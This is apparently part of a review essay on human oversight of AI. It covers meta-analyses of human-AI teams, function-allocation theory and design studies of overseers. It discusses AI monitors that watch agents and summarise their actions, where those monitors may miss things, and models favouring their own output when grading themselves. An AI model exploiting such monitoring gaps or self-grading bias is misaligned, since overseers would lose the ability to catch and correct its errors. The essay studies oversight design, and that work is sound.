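*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

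| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

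In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

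These results count against giving a weaker judge the final decision, but they are weak evidence about the compensatory principle, because in most of the experiments the person and the AI both made the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be a loss. A summary by MIT Sloan is nevertheless headed "Combinations work when humans, AI do what they do best". The 2026 analysis gives this claim more support, since combinations did better where people and AI divided the labour. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory, because studies that divided the labour may have differed in other ways.

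The average losses are also uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate frontier language models and mostly used simpler classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The 2026 estimate of the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the data for that estimate, with only small checks by people.

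Experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that in most of them, participants had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcome, but tended to do worse when people received explanations without feedback. If this holds up, an organisation that plants errors to test its overseers should also tell them which ones they missed.

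### If the AI is the better judge

If the only reason to have people oversee an AI is that they judge better, the case for oversight disappears one field at a time as AI improves. That case is still fairly strong for open-ended work, but it never was for routine monitoring, given what Fitts and colleagues wrote about the limits of human alertness. AI models' preference for their own output is another reason not to let a model grade itself.

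Even where the AI is better, a person may be worth keeping as a second check. In the illustration above, the person was the weaker checker but could still find 8 of the 10 faults the AI missed. This works only if the person misses different faults from the AI and cannot easily cancel its correct warnings. For example, a hospital could let a radiologist add findings freely but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses one of the AI's. The hospital would probably get more false alarms, which the illustration ignores. To find out whether the radiologist helps, it would have to compare the AI alone with the AI and radiologist together.

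Some reasons for human oversight apply regardless of whether people or software judge better. The law may require a person to oversee the decision, or patients may want someone who can answer for it. A hospital may also need radiologists who can read scans when the software fails. If it gives every scan to the software because the software reads them better, its radiologists will get no practice.

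## Can work be divided so that people stay in control?

A hospital that follows the complementarity principle keeps its radiologists in practice by still giving them scans to read. The software can check those scans too, so patients' care need not be much worse. The main drawback is that reading the scans takes up the radiologists' time.

Designers who treat the radiologists and the software as a joint cognitive system ask what the two together need to stay in control when conditions change. Hollnagel wants the joint system to always be able to reach its goals and anticipate what is coming.

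What counts as part of the system depends on what the designer is studying. Pilots and their cockpit automation form one joint system, and together with air traffic control they form part of a larger one. Hollnagel includes in the system whatever matters for control and can itself be controlled. Weather matters to a flight but nobody can control it, so it is outside the system and the crew has to work around it, for example by taking another route.

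Hollnagel still compares people with machines. He considers people good at anticipating and automation good at compensating, or correcting deviations as they occur. For example, an autopilot holds altitude through turbulence while the pilots notice a storm ahead. But pilots who never fly by hand may learn less about how the aircraft responds, and so anticipate less well. A designer may therefore have them do some of the compensating, even though the autopilot does it better.

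### Overlap on purpose

People's abilities and the demands on them vary over time, so no single division of work suits every situation. Hollnagel therefore proposes function congruence, in which the functions assigned to people and automation deliberately overlap.

In the steam generator accident, for example, a designer could let both the operator and a program close the valves. If alarms pile up, the operator hands control of the valves to the program. If a sensor fails and the program cannot identify which generator is damaged, the operator takes control back. This works only if the operator has practised a job that the program usually does. It also needs to be clear which of them has the job, or both may act, or neither.

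Hollnagel's grid of who monitors and who acts has four combinations, shown here for a company that runs a website.

| Who monitors | Who acts | Example | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | An engineer watches the servers and restarts them by hand | The engineer stays involved | The engineer gets overloaded and slows the system down |
| Person | Machine | An engineer watches while software balances the load | The machine corrects deviations better | The engineer depends on the software and understands less |
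| Machine | Person | An alarm calls an engineer, who makes the repair | The work is less monotonous | The engineer depends on the alarm and pays less attention |
| Machine | Machine | Software detects faults and restarts the servers | The system works well in the conditions its designers planned for | The engineer loses understanding and skill |

Every combination has a risk, including fully manual control, so following the complementarity principle takes more than automating less. Hollnagel warns most clearly about the last row. With function congruence, the company could have software restart the servers on most days and engineers on others.

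### Turning the principle into a method

Grote, Ryser and colleagues (2000), in *KOMPASS*, presented a method for complementary allocation in automated workplaces. It has criteria for the work system, for each person's job and for the link between person and machine. Four criteria concern that link:

- **Process transparency:** whether operators can see and understand what the process is doing.
- **Dynamic coupling:** whether they can vary how closely the machine ties them to a time, place or procedure.
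- **Decision authority:** whether the people responsible for the process also have the information and control they need.
- **Flexibility:** whether the division of work can change during operation.

Bye and colleagues instead based allocation on how much information an operator needs. Their FAME project, at the Halden Reactor Project, used models that describe a nuclear plant's functions together with its operators' tasks, which designers can use to work out that need. If the operator must decide when to isolate a steam generator, for example, a designer who automates the collection of pressure readings still has to display them.

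### Other meanings of "complementary"

Like the NRC staff, Baum and Laux (2026) use "complementary" for a division by strengths. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, they apply the term to people and AI when they work side by side, take tasks according to comparative advantage and form their judgements separately. Machine-learning researchers often use "complementarity" for what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone.

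These meanings do not always coincide. If software reads scans best without human involvement, a hospital has no synergy to gain, but it may still want radiologists to read some scans so that they can take over. Experiments that measure only immediate accuracy therefore provide little evidence about whether the complementarity principle works, because its benefit may appear months later, when something fails.

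### Is the principle definite enough to use?

De Winter and Dodou complain that the principle gives engineers no definite answer, and they cite Lintern and Sheridan in support. Lintern argues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on allocating functions. Sheridan points out that nobody has yet defined cooperation between people and machines in useful terms.

Overlap also costs money, because the organisation has to equip and train people for work that a machine usually does. And it can make it unclear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of AI in hiring and found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

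De Winter and Dodou also complain that such theories are hard to test, which seems right for the principle as a whole. But the principle depends on the claim that people who do part of a task handle its failures better than people who only watch, and researchers can test that claim.

The best reply to the demand for something definite may be a set of minimum requirements. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, do not look for the best allocation. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

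1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all its functions together, including at the busiest moments.
3. The allocation requires only a reasonable amount of coordination.
4. It suits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. Designers choose it deliberately, preferably before they build the technology.

A designer can use these principles to reject an allocation. For example, an automated cockpit may leave pilots with little to do for hours. If a controller then changes their route, they may have to reprogram the automation while talking to the controller and finding new charts. The pilots can do each of these jobs, but perhaps not all of them at once. A design can also fail because functions interact. If the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while automation controls the throttle, each change of speed may force the pilot to correct the pitch.

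Feigh and Pritchett also separate authority to carry out a function from responsibility for the result. People usually remain responsible after a machine takes over, so it can be unclear who is responsible even when their functions don't overlap. However, a left-over design would also meet Feigh and Pritchett's requirements if people could do everything it left them, so complementarity is not the only principle that satisfies them.

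### What the NRC staff found

Dickerson and colleagues reviewed research on function allocation published since 1983. They searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening by title left 2,088, and screening by abstract left 638. After reading the full texts and following up reference lists, they kept 123.

Of these papers, 111 discussed how to keep people involved. All 111 favoured dynamic over static allocation, arguing that it helps people follow the situation, manage their workload, keep their skills and take over smoothly. Most recommended that a person decide when the allocation changes. A large majority recommended moderate automation, in which a person approves actions or can veto them, and many warned against automating everything that can be automated.

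Few of the papers cited the Fitts list, but Dickerson and colleagues saw its influence throughout. In nearly all the papers that discussed keeping people involved, people made the decisions, and machines typically did the routine work. The reviewers concluded that designers can still start by comparing the strengths and limitations of people and machines. So the review supports much of what the complementarity principle recommends, but partly for compensatory reasons.

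This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review counts what papers recommend and does not pool measurements of how much dynamic allocation helps. Researchers who write about keeping people involved are also unlikely to conclude that it isn't worth doing. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers discarded the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 hits, which they associate with broad topics such as function allocation itself. They recovered 44 sources by following up references but may have missed others. They also left out research on driving, which they considered too different from running a nuclear plant.

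Feigh and Pritchett warn that dynamic allocation makes work less predictable by changing who does what. Dynamic allocation may also fail to preserve skills. In one assembly system in the review, a robot takes over more tasks when the human worker slows down or makes too many errors, and gives them back when the worker improves. This may keep production going, but it takes practice away from a worker who may need it.

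### Designing oversight that people can do

Gaube and colleagues apply similar thinking to AI. In their framework, overseers can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available, they notice it and they interpret it correctly. The officers of the Royal Majesty failed at the second step when they missed the warning on the GPS display. To intervene, overseers also need authority, skill, willingness and an action they can take in the time available.

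The framework places oversight at several levels. A radiologist corrects an individual report, a developer looks for trends across many reports, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not test whether overseers who use the template catch more errors.

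Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, recruited twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI grader, and split them into four groups. Participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's grades for two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Most began by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they fell back on old grading habits.

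The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Every design sorted or grouped the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones, such as borderline fails. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would encourage overseers to regrade everything. Participants also wanted to know where the AI was weak, to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other overseers. The researchers combined these wishes with a theory of good work to produce twelve design considerations, but did not test whether the designs would improve oversight.

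A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed overseers in a real job for three months. They were the eight tutors of a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant to work on exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

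The tutors had enough freedom and the workload was manageable, but they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued it and found the work more stimulating |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
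| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued them but wanted them more often |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work but wanted continuing changes |
| Option to save conversations for later | Tutors discussed it little; one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to correct problems directly, but students could not reply |

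The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had criticised it for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Better software could reveal such conflicts, but someone with authority over the course still had to decide how the assistant should behave.

The study included only eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks, so it cannot show how well these changes would work elsewhere. It recorded how tutors experienced the work, but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A more enjoyable job may keep people attentive, but this has not yet been shown.

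### Close to the work or independent of it?

The complementarity principle keeps overseers close to the work, which may make it harder for them to judge it independently. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person the process needs to produce an output and a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who must approve every output is part of the process, and routine approval is not oversight. They count only the outside role as oversight, though one person can hold both.

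People who work inside a process become familiar with it, but they can lose critical distance. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has used an AI warning system in intensive care for so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of danger. The clinician may then overlook the same patients as the system. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or showing people where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Regular work without the AI might also help, because it makes people form their own view.

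### What keeps an overseer competent?

Occasional manual work is an old remedy for fading skills, and some organisations already use versions of it. Dickerson and colleagues report that US airport baggage screeners get training trials mixed in with real bags to keep them able to spot very rare threats. Control room staff at the US Missile Defense Agency train on a copy of the system because they may never have to operate the real controls.

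It is unclear how much practice is enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of the later procedures without AI, and detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much practice did not prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed, or longer periods without AI.

Research on older automation supports giving people active tasks, but neither study by Faas and colleagues measured whether such tasks help people catch an AI's errors. People clearly need information about the system's state, though Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people understand the system or intervene reliably.

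Overseers also need the authority to stop the system. The tutors could comment on conversations but could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student. But authority alone is not enough, since most of Anthropic's testers did not refuse the dangerous commands even though they could. An organisation could test all four measures by applying them to some overseers and not others, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

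### Can people keep up with AI agents?

Even a competent overseer may be too slow. The students in the statistics course had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to follow live, so they chose some to read afterwards. This scales better, but it can only improve future behaviour. That may be acceptable when an assistant gives a poor hint in a statistics exercise, but not when an agent can delete a company's records.

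People can also set limits in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. A person can't correct the braking in time but can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They suggest such limits may still work for AI agents that are too fast, opaque or numerous for people to supervise directly. Gaube and colleagues also think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment. Whoever sets the limits still needs to understand the work well enough to choose sensible ones and revise them when they fail.

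Other AI systems could also do some of the monitoring, watching every action and alerting a person to the suspicious ones. This puts the overseer in the third row of Hollnagel's table, where the risk is that the person comes to depend on the alarm. If the monitoring system also summarises what the agents did, the overseer may see events only as that system describes them.

Following the principle of function congruence, an overseer could keep some overlap here too by investigating the alerts and also reading a random sample of the original records that raised none. Reading the sample would give the overseer practice and help to show what the monitoring system misses, though a small sample would seldom contain a very rare failure. The organisation could also make agents wait for a person's approval before taking actions that nobody can undo, and run only as many agents as its overseers can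 handle. These limits would give up some of the speed that made the agents attractive, but a designer who follows the complementarity principle should sometimes be willing to accept that.
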